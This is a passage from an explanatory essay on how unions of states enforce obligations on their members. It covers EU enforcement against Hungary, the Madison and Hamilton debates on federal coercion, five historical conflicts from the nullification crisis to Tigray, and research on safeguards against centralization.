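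Article 7 had no visible effect in the Hungarian case. The European Parliament began the procedure in September 2018, and ministers were still receiving updates on it in June 2026. The Court of Justice has opened another route. On 21 April 2026 it ruled that a Hungarian law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality and transgender people to minors violated the EU's founding values in Article 2 of the treaty, the first time it had found a member in breach of that article. The Commission can now bring such a case, and later seek fines, without the other governments' unanimous agreement. The Court limited this to breaches that are "manifest and particularly serious", but the Court itself decides which breaches qualify.

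### Why the Commission brings fewer cases

The Commission sues member states much less than it once did. Kelemen and Pavone (2022), in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, found that its formal notices to member states rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, then fell to 643 in 2018. Referrals to the Court of Justice dropped by 87 per cent between 2004 and 2018, although the EU had gained more than ten members.

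Kelemen and Pavone call this forbearance, a deliberate choice not to enforce the law. The Commission needs governments' support to get its proposals passed, and governments dislike being sued. Kelemen and Pavone conducted 24 interviews, mostly with current and former Commission officials. They were repeatedly told that when José Manuel Barroso, who became the Commission's president in 2004, went to summits to win support for new policies, prime ministers complained to him about infringement cases. Barroso's office took closer control of these cases. It also introduced a procedure called EU Pilot, which required officials to discuss a suspected breach with the government before starting a formal case. Most career staff opposed it.

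The Commission, by contrast, says that dialogue resolves many breaches faster than litigation and lets it concentrate on the serious ones. In 2014 it presented the fall in cases as a sign that EU Pilot worked. A later Commission communication describes working with member governments as a key part of the Commission's role as guardian of the treaties.

Kelemen and Pavone looked for signs of a shift towards serious cases and found none. The Court assigns important cases to larger panels of judges, but it did not do so with the Commission's cases. The Commission also went on winning about 90 per cent of them, though this is weak evidence because the rate had little room to rise. Their stronger point is that complaints from the public reached record levels while the number of cases fell, which is hard to explain if members had simply become more law-abiding. But many of the people they interviewed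 had lost influence under Barroso and had reason to describe the change as political.

Other scholars stress different causes. Hofmann argues that the Commission has deliberately encouraged private lawsuits in national courts, which would make the Commission's own lawsuits less necessary. But for decades before 2004, questions from national courts and Commission cases had increased together. Waters (2023) finds in *The EU Commission* that repeated crises limited how much the Commission could enforce. This is compatible with forbearance, because the Commission has more reason not to antagonise governments when it needs their help in a crisis.

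The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) partly supports the Commission, finding that it had improved its handling of infringements but still took too long to close them. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) accepted nine of the auditors' ten recommendations. Neither document establishes the motive for the fall after 2004. The Commission can choose how likely it is to catch a shirker, and the governments it is supposed to catch influence that choice, whereas the game-theory model treats the likelihood as fixed.

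### Money, force and treaty change

The EU's budget is small. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU annual budget* puts the Council's position for 2026 at about €186 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of the members' combined income. Most of the money comes from national treasuries, in proportion to national income. These contributions resemble requisitions, but members pay them. In 2014 the Commission sent Britain an unexpected extra bill for €2.1 billion, and David Cameron, the prime minister, said Britain would not pay it by the deadline. Britain paid the following year, after negotiating a delay and subtracting its usual rebate.

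Members pay their contributions partly because refusing would put at risk much more than the payments they receive from the EU. Their firms rely on other members' courts to enforce the rules of the common market, and an open default would endanger the trust between members that supports this. Each national parliament must also approve the decision that sets the EU's sources of revenue, so governments have agreed in advance to what they owe.

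The EU has no police force it could send to make a government carry out a judgment. Europol, its police agency, shares information but cannot arrest anyone. Frontex, its border agency, employs armed guards, but they generally work under the instructions of the country that hosts them.

Every government must sign a change to the treaties, and every member must ratify it under its own constitution. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution, which ended the project. Governments put much of the constitution's content into the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009, and have made no comparable revision since.

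### Britain leaves

Since 2009 the treaty has also let any member leave. A government gives notice under Article 50, and membership ends after two years unless the parties agree on another date. Britain voted to leave in June 2016 by 51.9 per cent to 48.1 and left on 31 January 2020. The negotiations were bitter, but nobody threatened force, and Britain agreed to pay more than £30 billion for commitments it had made as a member.

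Leaving was still costly for Britain. Its official budget forecaster assumes that Brexit will make the economy about 4 per cent less productive in the long run than it would have been inside the EU. Most of the loss comes from new trade barriers, so the EU had no need to add a punishment. Large parties in France and Italy that once considered leaving the EU or its currency have since dropped the idea. Brexit may have persuaded them, though their voters had never been keen to leave.

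Some EU rules survived British withdrawal. Britain could have dropped the holiday pay rule from Lock's case, but its government wrote it into domestic law from January 2024. Britain had originally objected to the rule, but by then workers supported it enough, or employers were at least familiar enough with it, for it to last without the Court of Justice requiring it.

A member may leave the EU, but the others cannot expel it. Hungary under Orbán disobeyed the Court, yet it received billions from the EU and kept its vote. De Figueiredo and Weingast worry about members that a centre can trap, but Hungary did not want to leave and could obstruct the other members from inside.

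### A durable confederation or an unfinished federation?

People who see the EU as a durable confederation point out that it has lasted since 1958 while its members have kept control of taxes, armies and the treaties. They argue that it works because members can accept strict common rules on trade as long as no majority can tax their citizens or send their soldiers to war. A government that still finds the rules too strict can leave. This argument is incomplete because the EU has never had to organise its members' defence, for which most of them rely on the United States.

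Others see the EU as an unfinished federation whose powers do not match its tasks. It has a common currency but only a tiny budget to support members in a slump. In 2020 its governments agreed to borrow about €750 billion jointly for recovery from the pandemic, a step many had long opposed. The Court of Justice has also ruled on foreign policy. According to Wahl, it found in January 2026 that Hungary had broken EU law by voting against the agreed EU position on cannabis in a United Nations commission. Supporters of this view expect each crisis to push the EU further towards federation, or to break it if governments refuse.

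Both sides can find some evidence in recent disputes over vetoes. In December 2025 the Council used an emergency clause to freeze about €210 billion of Russian state assets indefinitely. This needed only a qualified majority, whereas the earlier freeze had to be renewed unanimously every six months. Hungary called the change unlawful. The governments had avoided a veto without amending the treaty, which is useful in an emergency but would worry any member that had relied on unanimity for protection.

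The other members could not get round every veto. Hungary held up a €90 billion loan to Ukraine for two months and gave way only after Orbán lost the election (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). In June 2026 it ended a two-year block on Ukraine's application to join the EU (*Brussels Signal*, 2026, *Hungary lifts veto on Ukraine's EU accession bid*). According to TVP World, the members also agreed to renew economic sanctions on Russia every twelve months instead of every six, which gives each of them fewer chances to threaten a veto.

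Hungary's new government still has the veto that its predecessor often used. Magyar got a call for faster Ukrainian accession deleted from a summit declaration. Abolishing vetoes would require unanimity, and small countries are especially reluctant to give theirs up. The next seven-year budget, which governments hoped to settle by the end of 2026, also needs the approval of all 27 members. Magyar said in July that he expected to get Hungary's asylum fines back because of this requirement. If he does, Hungary will have used its veto to recover fines that the Court imposed on it for breaking EU law.

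## What happens when a union uses force against a member?

The EU can subtract a fine from the money it pays a member, but this has little effect on a member that has stopped obeying the union altogether. The remaining option is armed force. Madison and Hamilton argued in 1787 that a union that sends troops against a member government is fighting a war rather than enforcing a law, and that the union would probably not survive the war. Madison had held the opposite view six years earlier.

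### The proposal of 1781

By 1780 the American states were failing to supply the army fighting for their independence. *Coercive Powers Amendment* (Ruppert, 2015) describes how New York's Assembly proposed that October that Congress order the commander-in-chief to march troops into any state that fell short and force it to deliver. A convention of northern states at Hartford backed the idea, but only for 1780 and 1781. James Warren of Massachusetts complained that the army would collect its own pay "by the point of the Bayonet".

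Madison, a young delegate from Virginia, helped turn the idea into a proposed amendment to the Articles of Confederation. His committee reported on 16 March 1781, two weeks after the Articles took effect. It argued that Congress already had an implied power to enforce its decisions, since the states had promised to abide by them (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Amendment to Give Congress Coercive Power over the States and Their Citizens*, 2024). The amendment would have made this power explicit, allowing Congress to use its land and sea forces against a disobedient state, seize ships and goods belonging to the state or its citizens, and cut off its trade until it complied.

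Madison expected to need very little force. He told Thomas Jefferson that two or three armed ships, deployed against a state's trade, would make it in the state's interest to obey promptly. He was also angry on Virginia's behalf, because some of the states best able to contribute were holding back while the army took supplies from southern states that the war had already exhausted.

A committee with one member from each state replaced the plan with two mild requests. The first was to let Congress impose wartime embargoes of up to sixty days, and the second was to have state tax collectors pay federal money directly to Congress's receivers. The states' delegates did not accept even these requests.

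### Why Madison changed his mind

In April 1787 Madison still wanted the union to have the power to coerce its member states. He wrote in *Vices of the Political System of the United States* that coercion is as essential to government as a penalty is to law. But in a letter that month, *James Madison to George Washington*, he called using force on "the collective will of a State" difficult and awkward. He wanted the new constitution to openly declare the right to use force, but make using it unnecessary.

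The plan that opened the Constitutional Convention therefore included a power "to call forth the force of the union" against a member that failed in its duty, according to the Convention's journal as reproduced by the Quill Project. On 31 May Madison himself asked the Convention to postpone the clause. According to his notes, *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, he had come to doubt that using force against a whole people was practicable, just or effective. He thought a state under attack would see the attack as a declaration of war rather than a punishment, and would probably consider itself free of the union. The Convention agreed to the postponement without opposition.

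Madison argued on 8 June that force would fail militarily. Even with all its resources, he thought, the nation could not enforce a decree against Massachusetts if a few neighbours helped it, because a small, compact population defending one edge of the country could defy the rest. He may have written these exact words after the speech, since Hazzard (2019), in *8 June*, reports the scholar Bilder's view that Madison later replaced the sheet on which they appear.

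Madison wanted to give the national legislature a veto over state laws, which would stop conflicts before they led to force. Gunning Bedford of Delaware argued in the debate that if a state ignored the new system too, force would be the only ultimate remedy, as in any other system. The Convention rejected the veto by seven states to three. That October, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison conceded much of Bedford's point. He wrote that a state willing to violate the union's rights would not readily obey a court, and that force would then be necessary.

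His letters suggest that he changed his mind mainly because he had found an alternative. In 1781 he was trying to make requisitions on the states work. By 1787 he expected the centre to regulate trade and levy some taxes itself, so it would have fewer reasons to fight a state government. The end of the war probably mattered too, since Congress had an army in the field in 1781 and only a few hundred soldiers in 1787.

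### Hamilton's two ways for a confederacy to die

Hamilton developed the argument in *The Federalist 16*, published in December 1787. A confederacy without a large army can coerce a member only by sending other members against it. The stronger side then wins, whether or not the law supports it. Often several states have failed to pay, which gives them reason to defend one another, and a large state can win over its neighbours by claiming that everyone's liberty is in danger. An offender that finds no allies at home can turn to foreign powers, which are usually glad to see a rival union divided. Hamilton expected the first such war to dissolve the union, and he called this its violent death.

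He thought the union was more likely to end quietly, because states that had paid would find it easier to stop paying than to fight those that had not. The majority would also struggle to tell whether a state was unable or unwilling to pay, and this uncertainty would leave the majority free to punish its political opponents. An army strong enough to settle such disputes would cost more than the union could afford and would soon produce a military despotism.

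Hamilton's alternative was law that applies to individuals. It does not eliminate force, but it changes what a state must do to resist. A state legislature can quietly evade a requisition, but to stop a federal court from collecting a tax, it has to obstruct the court openly, and its own judges and citizens may refuse to go along. Hamilton admitted that no constitution could always prevent or control a feud that spread through much of a nation.

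### Five conflicts

| Conflict | Resisting members' share of the union's population | Who decided on force | Human cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullification crisis, 1832–1833 | About 5% | President and Congress | None | State backs down; tariff falls |
| Sonderbund War, 1847 | About 17% | A majority of cantons in the Diet | About 100 dead | Union wins and becomes a federation |
| German war, 1866 | About a third | A majority in the federal diet | Tens of thousands killed or wounded | Union loses and dissolves |
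| American Civil War, 1861–1865 | About 29% | President, then Congress | 620,000 to 750,000 dead | Union wins; slavery ends |
| Tigray war, 2020–2022 | About 6% | Prime minister and federal upper house | More than 600,000 dead | Peace agreement; war again in 2026 |

**South Carolina.** The American Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but in November 1832 a convention in South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void within the state and threatened secession if the federal government used force. President Jackson called disunion by armed force treason, strengthened the forts at Charleston and asked Congress for more power to collect the duties. The Senate passed the Force Bill by 32 votes to 1, after most of its opponents had left the chamber.

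The law followed Hamilton's design closely. It let customs officers move to a fort or a ship and hold goods until the importer paid in cash. The government could collect the duties without marching on the state legislature. To stop it, South Carolina would have had to fire first by attacking a federal customs post.

Congress paired the Force Act with a concession, a law that lowered the tariff in stages over nine years. Jackson signed both on the same day in March 1833. South Carolina then withdrew its ordinance against the tariff and, as a gesture, nullified the Force Act. The state had raised thousands of volunteers, but no other state had endorsed nullification. Because the threat and the concession came together, nobody can say how much each contributed to the state's retreat. The settlement did not change many minds in South Carolina, which was the first state to secede, in 1860.

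**The Sonderbund.** The Swiss Federal Treaty of 1815 forbade cantons to form alliances that harmed the Confederation or other cantons. Seven Catholic cantons formed one in 1845, the Sonderbund or "separate league". They had a serious grievance, because armed radicals from other cantons had twice tried to overthrow the government of Lucerne. Their opponents lacked the votes to act against them until liberals won control of Geneva and St Gallen. In the summer of 1847 the Diet ordered the league to dissolve, with twelve and a half of 22 votes in favour, according to Bouquet's *Guerre du Sonderbund*.

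The league refused, and on 4 November the Diet voted to dissolve it by force, according to Keystone-SDA's *Switzerland Sonderbund War (1847)*. The loyal cantons supplied the troops. Two cantons stayed neutral, according to Military History Now's *Charm Offensive* (2013). The federal army had almost 100,000 men. The league had about 79,000, but many of them were home guards.

The Diet chose Guillaume-Henri Dufour, a Genevan engineer and mapmaker, as commander on 21 October, according to his report on the campaign, *Rapport général du commandant en chef des troupes fédérales*. Dufour, who later helped found the Red Cross, told his troops to spare civilians, prisoners and the wounded. He first surrounded Fribourg, which was cut off from its allies and surrendered almost without a fight, and then concentrated his forces on Lucerne. The last canton surrendered on 29 November. Kiwix's *Sonderbund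 War* gives two counts of the federal dead, 60 and 78, and one of 33 for the league, so between 93 and 111 people died.

Much of this resembles what Hamilton described. The offending cantons acted as a group and asked foreign powers for help. Austria sent money and weapons, but the war ended while the great powers were still discussing whether to mediate. The defeated cantons had to pay for the war, though the new federal government forgave the remaining debt in 1852.

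The German Confederation, founded in 1815, was a loose union of several dozen states whose two great powers were Austria and Prussia. Unlike the American Congress of the 1780s, its diet in Frankfurt had a legal procedure for sending some members' troops against another. The procedure worked against weak members. In 1863, troops from Saxony and Hanover occupied Holstein, whose duke was the king of Denmark, and the Danes withdrew without fighting.

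Prussia's case was different. Austria and Prussia had taken Schleswig and Holstein from Denmark in 1864 and then quarrelled over them. When Austria asked the diet to decide the duchies' future, Prussia sent troops into Austrian-governed Holstein, although federal law forbade members to settle disputes by force. On 14 June 1866 the diet voted nine to six to mobilize against Prussia. The Prussian envoy replied that the vote had broken the federal treaty and that the Confederation no longer existed, which was almost exactly the response Madison had predicted.

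Prussia had already allied with Italy, which forced Austria to fight on two fronts. Most of the larger German states sided with Austria, but they never combined their armies effectively, and several small northern states joined Prussia. Prussia defeated Austria and Saxony at Königgrätz on 3 July, in a battle that killed or wounded more than 20,000 men. The war ended within seven weeks. Prussia annexed four of the states that had opposed it and in 1867 founded a new federation, in which about four-fifths of the people were Prussians.

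**The American Confederacy.** Seven southern states seceded after Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in November 1860, mainly because they believed a Republican government threatened slavery. The Constitution did not mention secession. James Buchanan, the outgoing president, thought secession unlawful but told Congress that it had no power to make war on a state, citing Madison's speech of 31 May 1787.

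Lincoln avoided the objection by denying that he was fighting states. His official position was that he was suppressing groups of individuals too powerful for the courts to handle. After Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter, a federal fort at Charleston, in April 1861, Lincoln asked the states for 75,000 militia. Congress was not in session and approved his measures later. Four more slave states joined the Confederacy rather than send troops against it, much as Hamilton had feared, but four others stayed in the Union.

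The northern states raised most of the early regiments, and about two million men eventually served in the Union's forces. The Confederacy hoped that Britain and France would recognise it, but neither did. Its defeat freed about four million enslaved people, and in 1869 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not secede on their own. No state government has waged war on the Union since, but states could still evade federal law. White Southerners used violence and fraud to keep Black citizens from voting, and after 1877 the federal government largely stopped trying to prevent it.

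**Tigray.** Ethiopia has been a federation of ethnically based regions since 1995. The Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed the northern region of Tigray, also dominated the national government until 2018. When the federal authorities postponed the 2020 elections because of the pandemic, Tigray held its regional vote anyway. The federal upper house declared the vote void and ordered the government to stop dealing with Tigray's leaders. In November 2020 Tigrayan forces seized federal army bases in the region. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed began an offensive, and the upper house voted to install an interim administration there.

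Tigray had only about one in seventeen of Ethiopia's people, but it had experienced officers and the heavy weapons from the captured bases. It faced the federal army, forces from the neighbouring Amhara region, and Eritrea. Here the central government was the side that brought in a foreign ally. Federal troops took Mekelle, the regional capital, within a month and lost it the following June. The government then largely cut Tigray off from food, banking and telephones. A peace agreement signed in Pretoria in November 2022 required the TPLF to disarm and the government to restore services. The African Union estimated that more than 600,000 people died, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tigray rebels in ‘full-blown’ war with govt*.

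The agreement did not last four years. By June 2026 Tigray was again outside federal control, and it took no part in that month's national elections, according to AFP's *Ethiopia appoints interim Tigray government*. In September, AFP's *Heavy fighting, telecoms disruption as Ethiopia conflict rages* (2026) reported that the TPLF had seized airports and attacked neighbouring regions. Each side blamed the other for starting the war. AFP also reported that Tigray had allied with other armed groups and moved closer to Eritrea, its enemy in the previous war.

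Fighters allied with the government entered Mekelle on 4 October after the TPLF withdrew. The new caretaker administration has six months to restore services and prepare an election, according to Kazziha (2026) in *Ethiopia sets up Tigray caretaker government as ex-fighters seek return*. Hundreds of former fighters had lined up to return to civilian life, while the TPLF called Tigrayans who worked with the federal government traitors. In late October, a TPLF commander was still vowing to fight, according to ABC News' *Ethiopia's Tigray rebels urged to disarm as commander vows to fight on* (2026).

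### Why the results differed

Relative strength best explains the extreme cases. The German diet voted for force against the strongest army in the union and lost. South Carolina was weak and alone, so a threat was enough. But population is a poor measure of strength. Tigray had a far smaller share of its union's population than the Sonderbund, yet it held out for two years because its soldiers were better prepared. The Sonderbund's seven cantons were separated by lakes, mountains and hostile territory, which let Dufour isolate Fribourg before he turned to Lucerne.

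A lawful vote did not decide any of these conflicts by itself. The Swiss and German diets both acted by narrow majorities, and the losers in both votes denied that the majority had the right to use force. Prussia's envoy made a respectable legal argument that the federal procedure for coercing a member did not allow for a general mobilization. Whether a decision persuades the uncommitted members seems to matter more. No state joined South Carolina in 1833, and only two Swiss cantons stayed out of the federal campaign in 1847, but Lincoln's call for troops in 1861 led four states to leave the Union.

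Dufour's restraint probably helped reconcile the Swiss, because a war with a hundred deaths leaves fewer families wanting revenge than one with hundreds of thousands. Restraint was also easier for him than for most commanders, because he had the larger army and his enemy surrendered quickly instead of fighting a long guerrilla campaign. In Tigray, hunger and atrocities against civilians gave people strong reasons to distrust the federal government after the fighting stopped, and may also have made its opponents less willing to surrender.

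The terms of peace differed just as much. South Carolina got a lower tariff, and the defeated Swiss cantons kept their governments and gained equal representation in a new chamber. Prussia abolished the governments of the states it annexed, so they could not rebel as members. The American federal government eventually made peace with white Southerners by abandoning Black citizens, so leniency towards a defeated member can harm people inside it.

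Ethiopia had written terms, but each side accused the other of breaking them. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Govt Sets Up Interim Administration in Tigray* (2026) reports that the government blames the TPLF for obstructing the Pretoria agreement. Tigrayan leaders complained that forces from outside the region still held western Tigray and kept people from returning home. In De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, a member that can deny the centre a victory gets a better bargain without fighting. Tigray could do this in 2021, but it got its bargain only after a catastrophic war.

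Hamilton and Madison were right about the danger of allies and foreign help, which appeared or were at least sought in all four wars. They were also right that a confederation is unlikely to survive such a war unchanged. Federations replaced both the Swiss and German confederations little more than a year after their wars began. Yet the Swiss federation included all the old confederation's members, which suggests that Hamilton underestimated how much a quick victory and tolerable terms could help keep members together.

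Five conflicts are far too few to show which of these conditions matters most. Even if strength, legitimacy, restraint and terms were each either present or absent, they could combine in sixteen ways. These conditions also tend to occur together, since a union that is much stronger than the offender can win quickly, show restraint and offer generous terms. Two of the five conflicts happened in the same country, and the first influenced the second. Famous wars are also a biased sample, because historians pay less attention to threats that worked without a war, such as the occupation of Holstein in 1863. Switzerland and the United States refute the claim that force against members always destroys a union, but these cases cannot show how often it does.

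## What stops the centre from absorbing its members?

A centre strong enough to defeat a rebellious member may also be strong enough to take over obedient ones. Opponents of the American Constitution expected this to happen gradually. Madison replied in January 1788 that the states were more likely to weaken the new government than it was to weaken them.

### Madison's prediction

Madison argued in *Federalist 45* that the centre would depend heavily on the states. State legislatures would elect the senators and have a large part in choosing the president, while the centre would have almost no influence over who held state office. The states would also employ far more people. In any district with one federal tax collector, Madison expected at least thirty or forty state officers. The federal powers were "few and defined" and mostly concerned war, diplomacy and foreign trade, so the centre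 would matter most in wartime, which Madison thought would be rare.

Madison argued in *Federalist No. 46* that popular loyalty and armed force would protect the states. He thought people would feel closer to their state governments, which dealt with their daily affairs and gave jobs to their friends. If the centre overreached, citizens could refuse to help its officers and state legislatures could obstruct them. A threat to the powers of all the states would unite them in resistance, and as a last resort they could fight. Madison estimated that the country could support a regular army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, who would face nearly half a million militiamen under officers chosen by the states.

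State and local governments still employ several times as many civilians as the federal government, but most of the other safeguards Madison relied on are gone. Voters have elected senators directly since 1913. The United States has about 1.3 million troops on active duty and roughly 430,000 in the National Guard, the modern form of the state militias, and the president can call the Guard into federal service.

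### Divided force before the Civil War

Madison's military argument was more realistic in the Union's first decades. *The Philadelphian system* describes the American Union of 1787 to 1861, in which a small federal army, the state militias and armed citizens each held part of the country's force. By contrast, each state in the usual European model monopolizes force within its borders. *Binding sovereigns* (Deudney 1996) calls this model Westphalian.

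The centre could therefore use a large force only if enough states supported its purpose. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked federal tax collectors. President Washington raised nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states, and the revolt collapsed. But in the War of 1812, which New England largely opposed, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to put their militias under federal command. As late as 1860 the regular army had only about 16,000 men.

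Deudney cites John C. Calhoun's distinction between the power to act and the power to prevent action. Calhoun was the South Carolina politician who led the case for nullification. The states had a great deal of power to prevent action, but it did not protect everyone who lived in them. Southern militias helped keep people enslaved, and the states' power to resist made it harder for the centre to interfere. The militias were not the only restraint on the centre, since Jackson's Democrats also had electoral reasons to keep it small. The Union's victory in 1865 ended the armed balance between the states and the centre.

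### Why one safeguard is not enough

Members that cannot fight the centre need other protection. Bednar (2008), in *Constituting the Robust Federation*, argues that every safeguard is imperfect and none is sufficient alone. Bednar's theory covers three kinds of opportunism: the centre may encroach on its members, a member may shirk its obligations, and a member may shift its burdens onto others, as New York did when it taxed imports bound for New Jersey and Connecticut.

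| Safeguard | How it can restrain the centre | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Members have seats in the centre, and its branches can block one another | Representatives may put party before state |
| Elections | Voters can remove leaders who overreach | Voters may credit or blame the wrong government |
| Parties | National leaders need allies in state politics | A party may win votes by encroaching |
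| Courts | Judges can annul a law or an order | Judges may favour the centre or depend on it |
| Retaliation | Members can withhold cooperation or leave | It hurts everyone, so members save it for serious breaches |

These safeguards suit different offences. A state would be unlikely to secede over one clause in a waste disposal law, but a court can strike out that clause and leave the rest in force. A court may, however, be helpless against a president who ignores it. In *Coverage* (2008), Bednar therefore examines how completely the safeguards together deter each kind of opportunism. The safeguards can also correct one another, as when judges overrule politicians.

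Safeguards sometimes miss encroachments by the centre and sometimes block its legitimate acts, and Bednar (2008), in *Redundancy*, warns that too much punishment can make members want to leave. Suppose a union has three safeguards, each of which misses 30 in 100 encroachments and blocks 10 in 100 legitimate acts. If any one of them can stop the centre, fewer than 3 in 100 encroachments get through, but the safeguards block 27 in 100 legitimate acts. If two must agree, they block only about 3 in 100 legitimate acts, but 22 in 100 encroachments get through.

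These figures assume that the safeguards err independently. But a party that wins the presidency and Congress can also appoint judges, so one election may weaken several safeguards together.

### How elections can encourage encroachment

Madison relied on voters to punish a centre that overreached, but Bednar's *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment* shows why they might reward it. Voters in Bednar's model re-elect leaders whose results reach a certain standard, though they cannot tell exactly who produced those results. A central government therefore tries to maximize its chance of reaching the standard, even if this makes voters worse off on average.

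Suppose the standard is 50 points. In its own field, the centre's result equals its ability plus or minus up to 20 points of luck. In a field that belongs to the states, the centre is only 90 per cent as effective, and the range of luck may be wider or narrower. The state government's ability also affects this range. A capable state produces successes for which the centre can try to claim credit, but it is also better at claiming that credit itself. In the table below, every result within a range is equally likely.

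| Central government | Choice | Average result | Range | Chance of re-election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Stays in its own field | 40 | 20 to 60 | 25% |
| Weak | Enters a risky state field | 36 | 0 to 72 | 31% |
| Strong | Stays in its own field | 60 | 40 to 80 | 75% |
| Strong | Enters a predictable state field | 54 | 50 to 58 | 100% |

Weak and strong governments both encroach, the weak as a gamble and the strong to avoid risk, so voters cannot treat encroachment as a sign of incompetence. A government of middling ability has neither reason to encroach. If its ability is 52, it has a better than even chance of success in its own field and a worse than even chance in a state field, however much luck matters there.

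Courts can help by making encroachment less effective. If legal challenges cut the centre's effectiveness in state fields from 90 to 80 per cent, neither government in the table gains by encroaching.

Bednar's result depends on voters caring about outcomes rather than constitutional boundaries. Bednar notes that Craig Volden's rival model instead assumes that voters know which level of government does a job better and punish the other for interfering. Real voters probably fall somewhere in between, and Bednar does not test her own model against election data.

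### Parties

Some political scientists think parties matter more than constitutional rules. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, quote William Riker's claim that "one can measure federalism by measuring parties". When national leaders choose a party's candidates for governor, a governor who resists them risks losing office, but they have to bargain with state organizations that choose their own candidates. Mexico had a federal constitution throughout the twentieth century, but its governors had little independence for decades because one party held every governorship and the president effectively chose its candidates.

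Filippov and colleagues want national and local politicians to depend on each other. National candidates need local activists to bring out voters, while local candidates benefit from a popular national party and may hope for national office later. Both therefore have reason to avoid a damaging fight over the division of powers. Leaders of a purely regional party have no such reason, since they may gain votes by attacking the union.

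The designers of a union can use more than the usual clauses on federal powers. Filippov and colleagues count the member states' election laws and political institutions as part of federal design. When a state fills many offices by election, for example, a national party has many local politicians there whose help it needs.

### Measuring centralization

Until recently, nobody had measured how much power members lose over the long run. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, did so for Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States. They scored each country every ten years from its founding (or from 1949 for Germany) to 2010, on a scale from 1 (the centre has exclusive control) to 7 (the members do). They scored lawmaking and administration separately in 22 policy fields, and added five scores for finance, such as how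 much of their own revenue members raise. Outside experts checked the resulting 3,871 scores, though the researchers admit that the scores are partly a matter of judgement.

Dardanelli and Mueller, in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Switzerland, 1848–2010*, show how differently the kinds of autonomy can change.

| Switzerland | Making law, 1850 | Making law, 2010 | Administering law, 1850 | Administering law, 2010 |
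|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all fields | 5.91 | 2.91 | 6.38 | 4.73 |
| Agriculture | 7 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Schools | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Criminal law | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Defence | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Media | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

All 81 changes in the Swiss policy scores showed power moving towards the centre, usually by a single point. The cantons' average score for money fell from 6.6 to 4.8, but they remained as free to borrow as in 1850. Conditions on federal grants became much stricter, but the grants stayed a small part of most cantons' revenue. The cantons kept much of their money and staff while increasingly carrying out laws made in Bern.

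The United States followed a similar path. Eighty-nine per cent of the changes in its law-making scores favoured the centre. Kincaid (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in the United States, 1790–2010*, finds slow, continual centralization in every field, which sped up slightly in the 1930s and much more in the 1960s and 1970s. State finances changed little, except that the federal government attached more conditions to its aid.

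By 2010 five of the six federations scored close to 3 for law-making, and Canada scored a point higher. Canada had begun as the most centralized of the four older federations and became the least centralized of all six. Germany and India also moved very slightly away from central control after 1980.

The University of Kent's *Research finds federalism still effective against would-be strongmen like Trump*, a summary of the project, calls the fear that states are destined to lose their powers unwarranted. Canada's experience supports that view, but it is too optimistic about the other five federations, where the centre now dominates law-making. Dardanelli and colleagues warn that if members keep losing law-making power, federalism could cease to be a distinct form of government. The project's averages also weight every field equally, so culture counts as much as defence.

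All six countries have been continuously democratic, so their members may look safer than members of federations generally. Dardanelli, in *Federalism and Regime Change*, reports that by 2020 federations that had gone through changes of regime divided policy powers much as the stable democracies did. Pakistan's provinces had more legislative autonomy than the members of any stable democracy except Canada. But most of these federations gave their members less fiscal and constitutional autonomy than the stable democracies did, and their centres still manipulated elections.

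### Which safeguards made a difference?

Dardanelli and colleagues found little evidence that constitutional features determined how far a federation centralized. American and Australian states and Swiss cantons lost a great deal of autonomy even though they hold all powers that the constitution does not give to the centre, while Canada's provinces gained autonomy without that protection. Australia and Switzerland both centralized heavily even though their voters decide on constitutional amendments, under rules such as the Swiss double majority. These features did not stop centralization, but six countries are too few to rule out that they slowed it.

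The constitution had more influence on how centralization happened. Switzerland mostly amended its constitution, Australia used federal money and court rulings, and the United States relied heavily on its courts. Voters therefore had a direct say in most major Swiss changes but not in most American ones.

The record gives Riker's theory only limited support. Parties became much less national in India without a matching shift of power to the states, while Switzerland centralized even though its parties had strong cantonal roots. But the researchers had to estimate how national the parties were, because no long-run data existed. They also did not measure how much national and local politicians depended on one another, so their results do little to test the theory of Filippov and colleagues.

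Courts had a clearer effect. Until 1949 Canada's final court of appeal was a committee of judges in London, which read the provinces' powers broadly. In 1925 it ruled that labour relations were mainly a provincial matter, and employment is the field in which Canada decentralized most. The American Supreme Court left little economic activity beyond federal control when it ruled in 1942 that Congress could limit how much wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. It reasoned that many such farmers together affected the national market.

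India's Supreme Court restrained a more drastic kind of encroachment. The constitution lets the central government dismiss a state's government and rule the state directly, which it did dozens of times for partisan reasons. In 1994 the court ruled that judges could review such dismissals, and they then became less common. Still, courts may be less independent than these cases suggest. Dardanelli and colleagues cite research showing that judges rarely stay at odds with public opinion and most elected politicians.

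### American disputes in 2025 and 2026

**Conditional funds.** The US Congress cannot order states to carry out its policies. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made states take ownership of radioactive waste if they failed to arrange for its disposal, reasoning that voters might blame state officials for a decision Congress had made. But Congress can offer states money to do so, and federal grants supply roughly a third of state revenue. The Court has set a loose limit on the conditions Congress can attach. In 1987 it let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. In 2012 it ruled that threatening all of a state's existing funds for Medicaid, the health programme for poorer Americans, was coercive.

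In 2025 the Trump administration required states to help with immigration enforcement to get transport and disaster grants. Congress had not set these conditions, and federal judges in Rhode Island ruled against both that autumn. In January 2026 the administration froze about $10 billion in child-care and welfare funds for five states with Democratic governors, citing fraud. A federal judge in New York temporarily blocked the freeze within days.

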